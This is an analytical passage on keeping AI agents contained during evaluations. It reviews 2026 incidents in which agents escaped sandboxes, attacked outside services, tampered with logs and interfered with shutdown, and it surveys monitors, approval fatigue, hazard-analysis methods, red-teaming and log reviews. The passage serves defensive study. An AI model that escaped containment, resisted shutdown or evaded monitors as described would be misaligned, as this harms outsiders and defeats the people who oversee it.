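Investigators and monitors both rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out as they work. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that this reasoning is becoming less dependable for oversight and that other methods cannot yet fully replace it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the problem will grow as models become more capable.

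Using one AI system to explain another also introduces automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still misled radiologists who could have done better without them.

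In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Automation bias may be weaker in containment than in radiology, since an engineer can sometimes check a monitor's output against a log, while a radiologist has only an ambiguous image. But an engineer with a thousand alerts to clear has little time to check.

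### The time condition

Oversight prevents harm only if the whole response finishes first:

T<sub>detect</sub> + T<sub>decide</sub> + T<sub>act</sub> < T<sub>harm</sub>

The first of the four durations runs from the start of the dangerous activity to the moment a person or an alarm notices it. The next two cover deciding what to do and doing it. T<sub>harm</sub> runs from the start of the activity to the harm. The condition failed in different ways in the incidents of 2026.

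| Activity | Until the alert | From the alert to containment | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 26 June | About a day | Staff let the run continue until the outage of 4 July | About eight days before the outage |
| OpenAI, from 8 July | 11 days | About a day | About three days before agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face |
| AISI, from 25 July | Three days | About an hour | Unknown, because it depended on how outsiders reacted |

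In June, OpenAI detected the activity with about a week left to act, and the failure was in the decision. In July, the decision hardly mattered because the break-in at Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert. AISI responded quickly once it knew, but detection took nearly all of the total time. Halving its response time would have saved half an hour, while monitoring the runs as they happened might have saved most of three days.

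An attack can quickly reduce the time human overseers have to respond. OpenAI found that its agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A team that checked its alerts only in the morning could have missed the whole progression.

OpenAI has since set much shorter time limits. Its monitoring system is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Detection and decision would then take about an hour in total. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

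If that is right, the new limits leave a comfortable margin. But OpenAI reached this conclusion after learning what the attack looked like, and the monitoring partly relies on visible reasoning. In June, the rule about pausing might have made more difference than faster detection. The responders had already traced the alert to the agents' message board, so they could not have dismissed it as false. However, that alert came from a network security tool, and the rule as published covers alerts from monitoring models' reasoning and actions.

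An hour is also too long to wait to prevent some kinds of harm. Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 systems in about an hour, and an agent can delete a database in seconds. A person can intervene in time for actions like these only by reviewing them before they happen.

### Approving actions in advance

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, and they wait for an answer, so the reviewer can always respond before the agent acts. But the reviewer may answer dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

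Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they scrutinise some things. However, a plan gives them more to disagree with, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

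Anthropic also ran an experiment to distinguish careless approval from approval of harmless requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but Anthropic recorded each tester's answer.

The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even early in a session the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

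An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that people had approved. People added little as a second layer behind the classifier, catching six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. If the two safeguards had failed independently, people would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

The study has weaknesses. The company was making the classifier the default at the time, so the result supported its product decision. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The 13.6% figure may not apply to a containment team, but a planner who assumes a much higher one should have evidence for it.

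Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or approval prompts for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws partly on data from late 2025, found that new users let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is a reasonable way to write software, but the agent no longer waits for approval, so oversight again depends on the user reacting in time.

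Anthropic's new default requires human approval less often. The classifier reviews each action, and manual approval resumes if it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. This is probably safer for routine work, but it resembles the arrangement that worried Bainbridge. A person who has approved nothing for hours has to judge the agent's actions just after the classifier has repeatedly blocked them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. They might do this better if they no longer had to approve hundreds of trivial commands, although the experiment did not test that.

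### Authority and willingness to stop

AISI's team ended the July runs and disabled internal access to the most capable models. The staff evidently had the authority to do this and were willing to use it. It is less clear who could have stopped OpenAI's run in June. OpenAI now plans to clarify who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems and allow work to resume.

Authority to stop an AI system is of little use without a working mechanism for doing so. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt every run of a given type, which suggests that responders could not easily do so before. In tests by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, sometimes despite an instruction to allow the shutdown.

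People's willingness to stop a test depends largely on what happens to them if they are wrong. An engineer who stops a week-long test because of a false alarm has to explain the lost work to colleagues, but nobody asks for an explanation when the engineer lets the test continue, which is usually the right decision.

A plan can reverse this by making a stop the default. OpenAI's new rule about pausing does this, and the company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. In the earlier example, pausing every flagged run would interrupt about one run in a thousand. The disruption is small if the pause affects only the flagged run, but much larger if every alert halts the whole evaluation.

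### Legal duties of oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The two articles cover the five conditions unevenly.

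| Condition | What the articles require |
|---|---|
| Seeing the event | Overseers can monitor the system and detect anomalies |
| Understanding it | They understand the system's abilities and limits, can interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias |
| Having time | No time limit, but a "stop" button or similar procedure must bring the system to a safe halt |
| Having authority | Deployers choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
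| Being willing | No direct requirement |

The EU AI Act's provision on automation bias is weak. It requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, which a company might try to satisfy with a training course. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, such a course would do little to reduce the bias.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. If each independently caught 13.6% of errors, together they would catch about 25%.

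These duties do not apply yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that recent amendments postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and to August 2028 for the other. Even then, they would probably not cover the billing company's agent, because the Act does not list repairing a billing program as a high-risk use.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and raised two objections. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person overseeing the system instead of fixing it or deciding not to use it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed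 oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system.

Defenders of the EU AI Act can fairly reply to critics that the law does not treat human oversight as sufficient. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to reduce risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include rules on data, accuracy and security. But companies may still behave as if oversight were enough. A practitioner in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI system once somebody is checking it.

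People can catch problems that no designer foresaw, as the software maintainer did in AISI's July incident. This is evidence for human judgment, but it comes from unusually favourable conditions that few containment plans reproduce in full. The maintainer had only one proposed change to consider, knew the project well, faced no deadline, had full authority to refuse, and lost nothing by refusing.

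Green's demand for evidence is compatible with both replies, since he does not argue for removing people from every decision. To meet it, the billing company would have to show that its engineer recognises and stops dangerous actions, not just that an engineer is on duty. A small company may find that burdensome, but without such evidence it has little basis for relying on A6.

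## Methods for finding failure modes in advance

Before the billing company can gather evidence about its engineer or any other part of its plan, it has to work out which failures to look for. Safety engineers have several methods for this, but most were developed in other industries for machines that break down, and a contained agent may also look for a way to escape.

Suppose the company replaces its package store with a gate, a small program that fetches software packages for the agent if they are on an approved list and refuses all other requests. The sandbox can connect only to the gate. The gate logs every request and alerts the engineer to refusals, and the engineer can close the gate.

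### Scoring each part's failures

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a system part by part and writes down how each part could fail and what would happen then. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it is likely to occur and for detectability, where a high score means that the failure is hard to detect. It multiplies the three scores and deals with the highest products first. A team might score three of the gate's failures like this:

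| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong network setting connects the sandbox directly to the internet | The agent can bypass the gate | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |
| An unknown flaw in the gate's software lets the agent take it over | The agent can use the gate's own connection | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |
| The approved list contains an outdated package | Some repairs need redoing | 4 | 9 | 8 | 288 |

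The wrong setting ranks well above the unknown flaw, which seems sensible given the incidents in Irregular's environments. But the outdated package, which is only a nuisance, ties with an open internet connection, because their severity and occurrence scores are swapped and the product is the same. Such ties are common, since the thousand possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*).

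The scores are also only ranks. They show which of two failures is more frequent but not by how much, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. If each step on the occurrence scale stood for a tenfold change in frequency, the wrong setting would be a hundred times as likely as the flaw, yet its product is less than twice as large. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on IT security, shows that risks with the same score can differ almost a thousandfold. Many of the worst containment failures have high severity and low occurrence, and PTCOG (2026), a professional group for particle radiotherapy, warns that the products are particularly unreliable in such cases.

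*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) also questions whether a hazard is less severe because people can detect it. For the gate, the answer depends on when they detect it. If the team tries to open a web page from the sandbox before every run, it might reasonably cut the setting's detectability score from 8 to 2 and the product to 72, because somebody will correct the mistake before the agent starts. A log checked the next morning would also make the open connection easy to detect, but the agent may already have used it by then.

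A simple remedy is to sort failures by severity first and use the other scores only to break ties. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) ranked failures in a UK hospital's lung radiotherapy service both by the product of their scores and by severity. Treating the wrong patient had a product of only 40, which put it outside the top ten, but it came near the top when they sorted by severity. The scores were also unreliable, since before the team met to agree on them, its members differed by more than five points on at least one scale for half of the failures.

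Hospitals also allow a rare comparison between an FMEA and what went wrong. At Gilmore and Rowbottom's hospital, 13 of 38 reported incidents matched nothing on the team's list. Shebl and colleagues studied two teams that had analysed the use of two antibiotics. Of 22 reported incidents, 13 were of types the teams had foreseen, but the teams had missed the most common type, in which a patient did not get a dose at all. Omissions may be easy to overlook when a team goes through a process step by step. The equivalent for the gate would be an alert it never sends.

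### Working backwards from the breach

A fault tree starts from the event that the team wants to prevent and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the billing company adds a firewall outside the gate, so that the agent can reach an unapproved address only if both layers fail:

```
Agent reaches an unapproved address
|
+-- needs BOTH of these
    |
    +-- Gate fails, through EITHER
    |     - a wrong network setting
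    |     - a flaw in the gate's software
    |
    +-- Firewall fails, through EITHER
          - a wrong rule
          - a flaw in the firewall's software
```

The tree gives four pairs of failures that would each be enough for a breach. The team can learn more by looking for causes that appear on both branches. If the same administrator password controls both layers, an agent that obtains it needs only that one failure. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards. Writing about the 2026 incidents, Raftari likewise argues that extra layers add little protection when they depend on the same service or credential.

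Nuclear engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model. Let *Q* be the chance that a layer fails, and let β be the share of those failures whose cause also defeats the other layer. The chance that both layers fail is then about

β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)².

If each of two layers fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent (β = 0), both fail at once 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times as high. Shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of these joint failures.

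Adding a third layer with the same shared causes would reduce the chance of a breach only from about 0.11% to 0.10%. Halving β would reduce it to about 0.06%. The company would therefore do better to give the two layers different passwords, administrators and software than to buy another layer of the same kind.

Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from long records of past failures. Nobody has a comparable record for gates that hold agents, so the 10% here is only an illustration. The model still shows that a claim of 0.01% depends almost entirely on the gates failing independently.

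A fault tree shows only the causes of the event at the top, which somebody has to choose. If AISI had drawn a tree for "an agent breaks out of the sandbox", the tree would not have covered the harm that agents did in July through a connection they were allowed to use.

### Unsafe commands

Some accidents happen even when every part does what its designers intended. Google described one of its own in a 2024 article. An automatic tool reduced the computing quota of any service that seemed to be using less than its share. In 2021 the tool received a usage figure that was far too low for a critical service, and from that figure it correctly calculated a quota that was far too small. Google delayed such cuts by several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the system sent no alert that a cut was pending. The cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

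Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson has been developing since 2004, is meant to find this kind of problem. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, with commands going down and information coming back up:

```
                  engineer
                   |    ^
     close, reopen |    | alerts, log
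                   v    |
                    gate
                   |    ^
     allow, refuse |    | requests
                   v    |
                   agent
```

For every command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Type | The gate refuses a request | The engineer closes the gate |
|---|---|---|
| The command is missing | The gate passes an unapproved request | The engineer reads an alert and leaves the gate open |
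| The command itself does harm | The gate refuses a security fix that the sandbox needs | Closing the gate also stops the log, so nobody can see what the agent does next |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The gate checks a request after sending it on | The engineer closes the gate after data has left |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The gate forgets its rules when it restarts | The engineer reopens the gate before finding the cause |

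Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe command. Even with no broken parts, the engineer might leave the gate open because the alert is stuck in a queue, because the last forty alerts were false, or because only a manager who is on holiday can authorise closing it.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a hypothetical agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak its code. In one scenario, staff detect an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because of commercial pressure. In another, the agent stores information in ordinary files, which lets it keep plans after its memory is supposed to have been wiped. In a third, the agent persuades the human auditor to approve something suspicious.

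In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a typical AI company's internal coding agent, which they reconstructed from public documents. Using STPA, they identified a scenario in which a command to stop the agent arrives too late because approval is slow or the warning is delayed. With a related method for early designs, they found that published safety policies name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can cut it back. They also considered how pressure to be productive in everyday work can loosen permissions, alert thresholds and code review, so that safeguards that look separate may weaken together. The beta-factor model would treat this pressure as a shared cause, although no single event marks it.

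Neither study had access to a company's internal systems, so the failures they describe are plausible but unconfirmed. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would probably have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards from the same documents. They declined to rank their findings because they had no data on how often such failures happen. This avoids the false precision of FMEA scores but leaves teams with a long list of hazards and no guidance on which to address first.

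### An opponent that can think

Engineers can measure how often a worn pump fails, but a gate's rate of accidental failure is a poor guide to the risk from an agent that is trying to get past it, because the agent can search for weaknesses. Suppose one request in a million triggers an unknown flaw. At a thousand ordinary requests a day, the flaw would cause a failure about once every three years, but an agent that can read the gate's code might construct the right request in an afternoon.

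An opponent can also use one failure to cause the next. Once an agent controls the gate, it can use the gate's passwords and network position to attack the firewall. The 0.01% probability then no longer applies, even if the two layers had no shared cause of failure. Unlike a pump, an opponent also responds to repairs, as OpenAI's agents did when they rebuilt their message board.

In threat modelling, a team writes down who might attack the system, what they want to achieve, what they can do and which routes are open to them. The billing company's list should start with the agent itself, which aims to pass the bug-fixing test and can write programs and keep trying requests for hours. The list should also include an outsider who hides instructions in an approved package.

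This exercise can change the results of the other methods. If the team concludes that the agent is good at finding software flaws, it might raise the unknown flaw's occurrence score from 2 to 4. That would double the product to 324, putting the flaw above the wrong network setting in the ranking. Mylius uses threat modelling to supply the hazards for an STPA, whose scenarios can then lead the team to revise the threat model. Without this step, analysts can implicitly assume that everyone is doing their best. Carlucci and colleagues concede that the method they used to study everyday work makes this assumption, and that an agent deliberately evading its monitors would violate it.

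A pre-mortem is a quicker and simpler exercise, which takes about an hour and needs no special training. The team imagines that the plan has already failed and asks why. The billing company's manager might say, "It is March, and our test data is on a public website. What happened?" Each person writes down an answer alone before the group discusses them. A junior engineer who would hesitate to call the plan unsafe may find it easier to write that nobody had read the alerts since January. Another might admit that colleagues often open a temporary connection when the gate is slow. The exercise can only uncover problems that the participants know about or can imagine.

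### Comparisons of the methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compares System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In the experiment, 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with each group using a different method on each system. STPA produced 44% of the software safety requirements that the students reported, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. The average times were 116, 94 and 88 minutes respectively, so STPA took longest but still produced slightly more requirements per hour than FMEA.

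The result is encouraging for STPA, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each method's figures seem to come from only three group reports. The three shares add up to 100%, so they show how the reported requirements were divided among the methods, not how much of the full list each method found. The students also had little experience of safety analysis, and the experiment concerned software requirements, an area where STPA is strong. Still, the result is consistent with a 2014 review by Teikari for the Finnish research centre VTT, which notes that STPA has found faults in some systems that the older methods missed.

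A second comparison suggests using more than one method matters at least as much as choosing the best one. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops on a London service for patients taking blood-thinning drugs. One group spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72 risks. The other spent two hours on structured "what if" questions, which resemble a pre-mortem, and found 61. Fewer than half of each group's risks appeared on the other's list, and none of the 12 risks the FMEA group rated most serious fully matched a risk the other group found.

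Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by counting how many fish from one catch turn up again in a second. Potts and colleagues applied the same calculation to the two lists and estimated that the service had about 190 risks, roughly 80 of which both groups had missed. The true number may be higher, because the calculation assumes that all risks are equally easy to find. Obvious risks are likely to appear on both lists, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

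The workshops also missed the problems that earlier investigations had identified as most serious, which arose when patients moved between organisations. Both groups worked from a diagram that covered only the service itself. A containment team could make the same mistake if it diagrams its own systems carefully but shows a partner's test environment as a single box.

| Method | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
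|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Faults in single parts, including dull ones such as wrong settings | Omissions, and harm from parts that work as designed |
| Fault tree | Combinations and shared causes behind a known event | Events that nobody put at the top |
| STPA | Late or missing commands, bad information, organisational causes | Deliberate attacks, unless a threat model supplies them |
| Threat modelling | Deliberate searches and attacks in several steps | Accidents, and opponents nobody thought of |
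| Pre-mortem | Doubts that staff already have | Anything outside the team's knowledge |

The rows on threat modelling and pre-mortems rest more on reasoning about how these methods work than on measurement.

### The 2026 failures and the problem of hindsight

Anyone who knows how the 2026 incidents ended can fit their causes into one of these methods. In *Tenerife Accident Analysis*, Ozturk, Sakalli and colleagues (2023) compared methods on the Tenerife air disaster and found the most causes with STPA's sister method for investigating accidents. They already knew what had happened, so their comparison shows how well the methods organise an explanation, which is easier than making a prediction.

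*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes a fairer test at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Staff received descriptions of real control systems and applied STPA without being told that the systems contained known flaws. Every group found real flaws that the original designers and reviewers had missed. However, Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. The report also describes no comparison group using another method, so part of the success may have come from having new people review the systems.

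By that standard, the strongest case among the 2026 failures is OpenAI's decision in June to let a run continue after an alert. Mylius had described late shutdowns before OpenAI disclosed the incident, and so had Carlucci and colleagues. The two papers are not fully independent, because Mylius commented on the later one. It is also unclear whether the commercial pressure in Mylius's scenario played any part at OpenAI. Mylius also came close to predicting the message board by describing an agent that keeps information in shared files. But that agent preserves its own plans between tasks, while OpenAI's agents exchanged messages across many runs. Such near misses deserve only partial credit, because a long enough list of scenarios will include one that resembles almost any later event.

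An FMEA of the environments Irregular built would very probably have listed a wrong network setting, which is one of the first things that can go wrong with a machine meant to be offline. But Anthropic would have had to include its partner's systems in the analysis, and then check the setting instead of just listing it. Raftari describes a similar gap in Anthropic's search for incidents, which covered 141,006 test sessions but left out the ones that contained the January break-in. An FMEA of the search might have listed missing records as a possible failure.

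AISI's July exercise is weak evidence for the value of any of these methods, because AISI had knowingly accepted the risk of open internet access. A threat model might have made the danger to outsiders more vivid, but someone would still have had to reconsider the decision.

The methods would also have done little to reveal specific flaws such as Copy Fail. A team can list "unknown flaw in the kernel" without knowing where the flaw is. The entry is still useful if it leads the team to ask what an agent could reach after exploiting such a flaw. The link between unsolvable tasks and break-ins was probably the hardest to foresee, though it seems obvious now. To find it, a team analysing the gate would have had to treat the choice of test questions as part of the containment system.

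These analyses were much less expensive than the incidents. The radiotherapy FMEA took about 30 hours of staff time. Google reports finding hundreds of scenarios with STPA, with each analysis taking a few engineer-weeks, and Klein, Barroso and Holthaus were still teaching the method there in 2026 (*STPA for Software Workshop*). A company as small as the billing firm could reasonably start with a pre-mortem that includes the cloud provider, write a one-page FMEA of the gate, and check the command that closes the gate against STPA's four types of unsafe command. It could then test the most important entries with simple measurements or by giving the gate to a red team, which is a group of people or models told to find ways a safeguard fails.

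## Testing whether the assumptions hold

The billing company can test for most of the failures on its list, some of them in minutes. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI changed how they test their containment after the incidents of 2026, and much of what they adopted would also work on a small scale. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that it had also needed a process for verifying that configuration.

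### Checking the boundary before each run

Evaluators can start verifying a sandbox by reading its settings, but these show only what somebody intended. A short script that runs inside the sandbox, under the agent's own account, shows what the sandbox actually allows. The billing company's script might make five requests:

| Request | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Fetch an approved package from the gate | The package arrives |
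| Fetch a package that is not on the list | The gate refuses, and the engineer gets an alert |
| Open a public website | No connection |
| Contact another run's sandbox | No connection |
| Save a file where other runs could read it | The system refuses |

The first request is a control for the others. If it fails too, the whole network may be down, and the refusals are not evidence that the containment works.

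The script checks only the routes somebody thought of, and only when it runs. OpenAI is adding programs that keep testing whether its controls work, and tripwires, which are decoys that set off an alarm when touched. A network check also can't show what the sandbox already contains. In the test AISI described, the OpenClaw agent worked out its operator's name with almost all outside connections blocked.

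Software can enforce part of the check. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the strict setting of its evaluation platform prevents a task that requests internet access from starting unless the person launching the test has allowed it. But METR warns that the platform's guarantees apply to only one type of sandbox, and that anyone using another has to verify the isolation independently.

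The names used in a test need checking too. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that one of its models attacked a real website during a test run by Irregular, because the site's address matched that of the fictional target. Anthropic and Google had the same problem in Irregular's tests. Evaluators can look up every invented company before a run, or use web addresses ending in ".example", which nobody can register. The second option is safer but makes the exercise look less real.

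### Confirming that the task is solvable

Impossible tasks contributed to several of the incidents, so Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that each task has a solution, and AISI is adding checks that the intended route works. The most convincing check is for someone who knows the answer to complete the task with exactly the agent's permissions. A solution that worked on the designer's laptop is much weaker evidence, because the laptop probably had internet access. For the billing company, an engineer could make one of the repairs by hand, using only packages from the gate.

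A task can also become impossible after the run starts. In the January incident, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. It then tried to abort, but Anthropic had misconfigured the abort command, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A pre-run check should therefore test that the agent can quit, and a monitor should confirm during the run that the target is still reachable.

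Broken tasks are probably common. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automatic warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. These were training tasks, so the rate for tests may differ.

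A benchmark meant to measure skills beyond those of current models has to include tasks that no model has solved, and nobody may know whether all of them can be solved. Evaluators who keep such tasks need to give the agent an acceptable way to stop, and they need to watch those runs more closely.

### Red-teaming the sandbox inside another one

Pre-run checks cover known mistakes. To find others, Anthropic recommends asking the model that evaluators are about to test to check the sandbox. The model studies the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally the exercise takes place inside a second sandbox, so that an escape from the first does no harm.

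AISI built a public benchmark on this principle in March 2026. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes its 18 scenarios, each in a container that runs inside a hardened virtual machine. The models often escaped containers with common configuration mistakes. The largest models also solved some scenarios of intermediate difficulty, but none solved the hardest, which AISI estimates would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Every successful escape used a flaw that was already public. During development of the benchmark, one model found an unintended way out of a container, which is a good reason to run the container inside a virtual machine.

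Each doubling of computation raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. A red team that has only an afternoon to test will therefore tend to underestimate what agents can do in a long evaluation. Anthropic similarly recommends testing at length before evaluations that may involve thousands of runs.

A failed escape is weaker evidence than a successful one. It shows that this model did not find a way out with this much effort, provided the model really tried. A second sandbox adds less protection if it shares a weakness with the first, such as a flaw in the host's kernel.

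The test also needs to be repeated after repairs. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July after fixing the package service, and agents were back on the internet by the next day. Raftari proposes resuming evaluations only after a supervised attack on the repaired boundary has failed. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to red-team its research environments regularly, and aims eventually to do this continuously.

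### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic's new monitor for testing environments steps in if an agent aggressively tries to probe or leave the sandbox, or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic advises outside evaluators to give their monitors the scope of the exercise, since an attack that is acceptable against one machine may be a crime against another.

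To see whether its monitors would have worked, Anthropic ran them on the records of three of its four incidents. It found that the new monitor reliably catches this kind of behaviour. The older ones did less well:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers on released models | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
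| Classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| Offline monitor that reads records later | Probably would have missed it | Would have flagged it | Would have flagged it, but probably only because the model had remarked on the harm |

The offline monitor probably would have missed the most serious case because the model described the environment as simulated in its written reasoning. Raftari recommends that monitors judge actions and their effects, even when the reasoning looks harmless.

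The cyber classifiers' perfect score is less impressive than it looks because they would also have stopped a properly isolated exercise. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. They also flagged more than 40% of the turns in each record, including many before the model reached the internet. The Claude Code classifier was too lenient with the research model, perhaps because it is instructed to allow intended hacking exercises and this run looked like one.

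OpenAI also tested the model that reviews risky actions in its coding product on runs from the Hugging Face incident. In these preliminary experiments, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. All these results come from replaying known incidents, and a monitor's builders can adjust it until it catches those. It would help to know how each monitor performs on incidents its builders have never seen, and how often it stops runs that stayed within scope.

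### Stop drills

A monitor's alert is useless if nobody can stop the agent. To test whether they can, someone at the billing company could trigger a harmless alert during an ordinary run, without warning the engineer, and measure how long it takes for every copy of the agent to stop. The tester should confirm the stop from outside the sandbox, for instance by checking that requests to the AI model have stopped, because a control panel can list a run as stopped while part of it is still running.

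In their August plans, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI describe tools and rules for stopping runs but no regular drills. OpenAI's planned tool will halt every run of a given type. A drill could show whether staff can find the right type quickly and whether that type includes every run it should.

Raftari suggests measuring how long the alert and the stop take under a realistic workload, with several runs at once, and comparing that with the shortest time in which an agent could do harm. Each of these drills is a deliberate false alarm, though, so a company that holds too many may teach its staff to respond slowly.

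### Log reviews and their coverage

Reviewing the logs is the last chance to find failures that set off no alarm. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records. Its first large search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and Anthropic had found three incidents by the day after the search began. To disclose them quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs, which included the January incident, in August while collecting records for METR.

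Reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have revealed incidents in runs left out of the review. The share of incidents a review finds is roughly the share of runs it covers multiplied by the share of incidents it recognises in those runs. A review that covers 80% of runs and recognises 95% of incidents finds 76% of them. Perfect recognition would raise this to 80%, while complete coverage would raise it to 95%. This assumes that incidents are equally common in the runs left out, but they may be more common there, because runs that people forget to review often went unmonitored too.

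Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training environments and many evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million records, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This greatly improves coverage, but it provides little evidence of how well the search recognises incidents. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. The first stage might also miss harm that left no sign of internet access, such as agents exchanging notes through an internal service.

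Reviewers can measure recognition by planting invented incidents in the logs and counting how many the search finds. They can measure coverage by comparing the logs with an independent record of what ran. For example, the billing company could check that it has a log for every hour of server time on the cloud provider's invoice. Raftari wants companies to report these figures because, without them, a search that finds no incidents is weak evidence that none occurred.

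Log reviews also assume that the logs are intact, and Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with theirs.

Even a late review can be informative. OpenAI's reconstruction dates the first file that an agent left in the package service to 20 April, almost twelve weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Regular checks of the service's contents might have led someone to ask why agents could save files there at all.

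### The limits of a clean record

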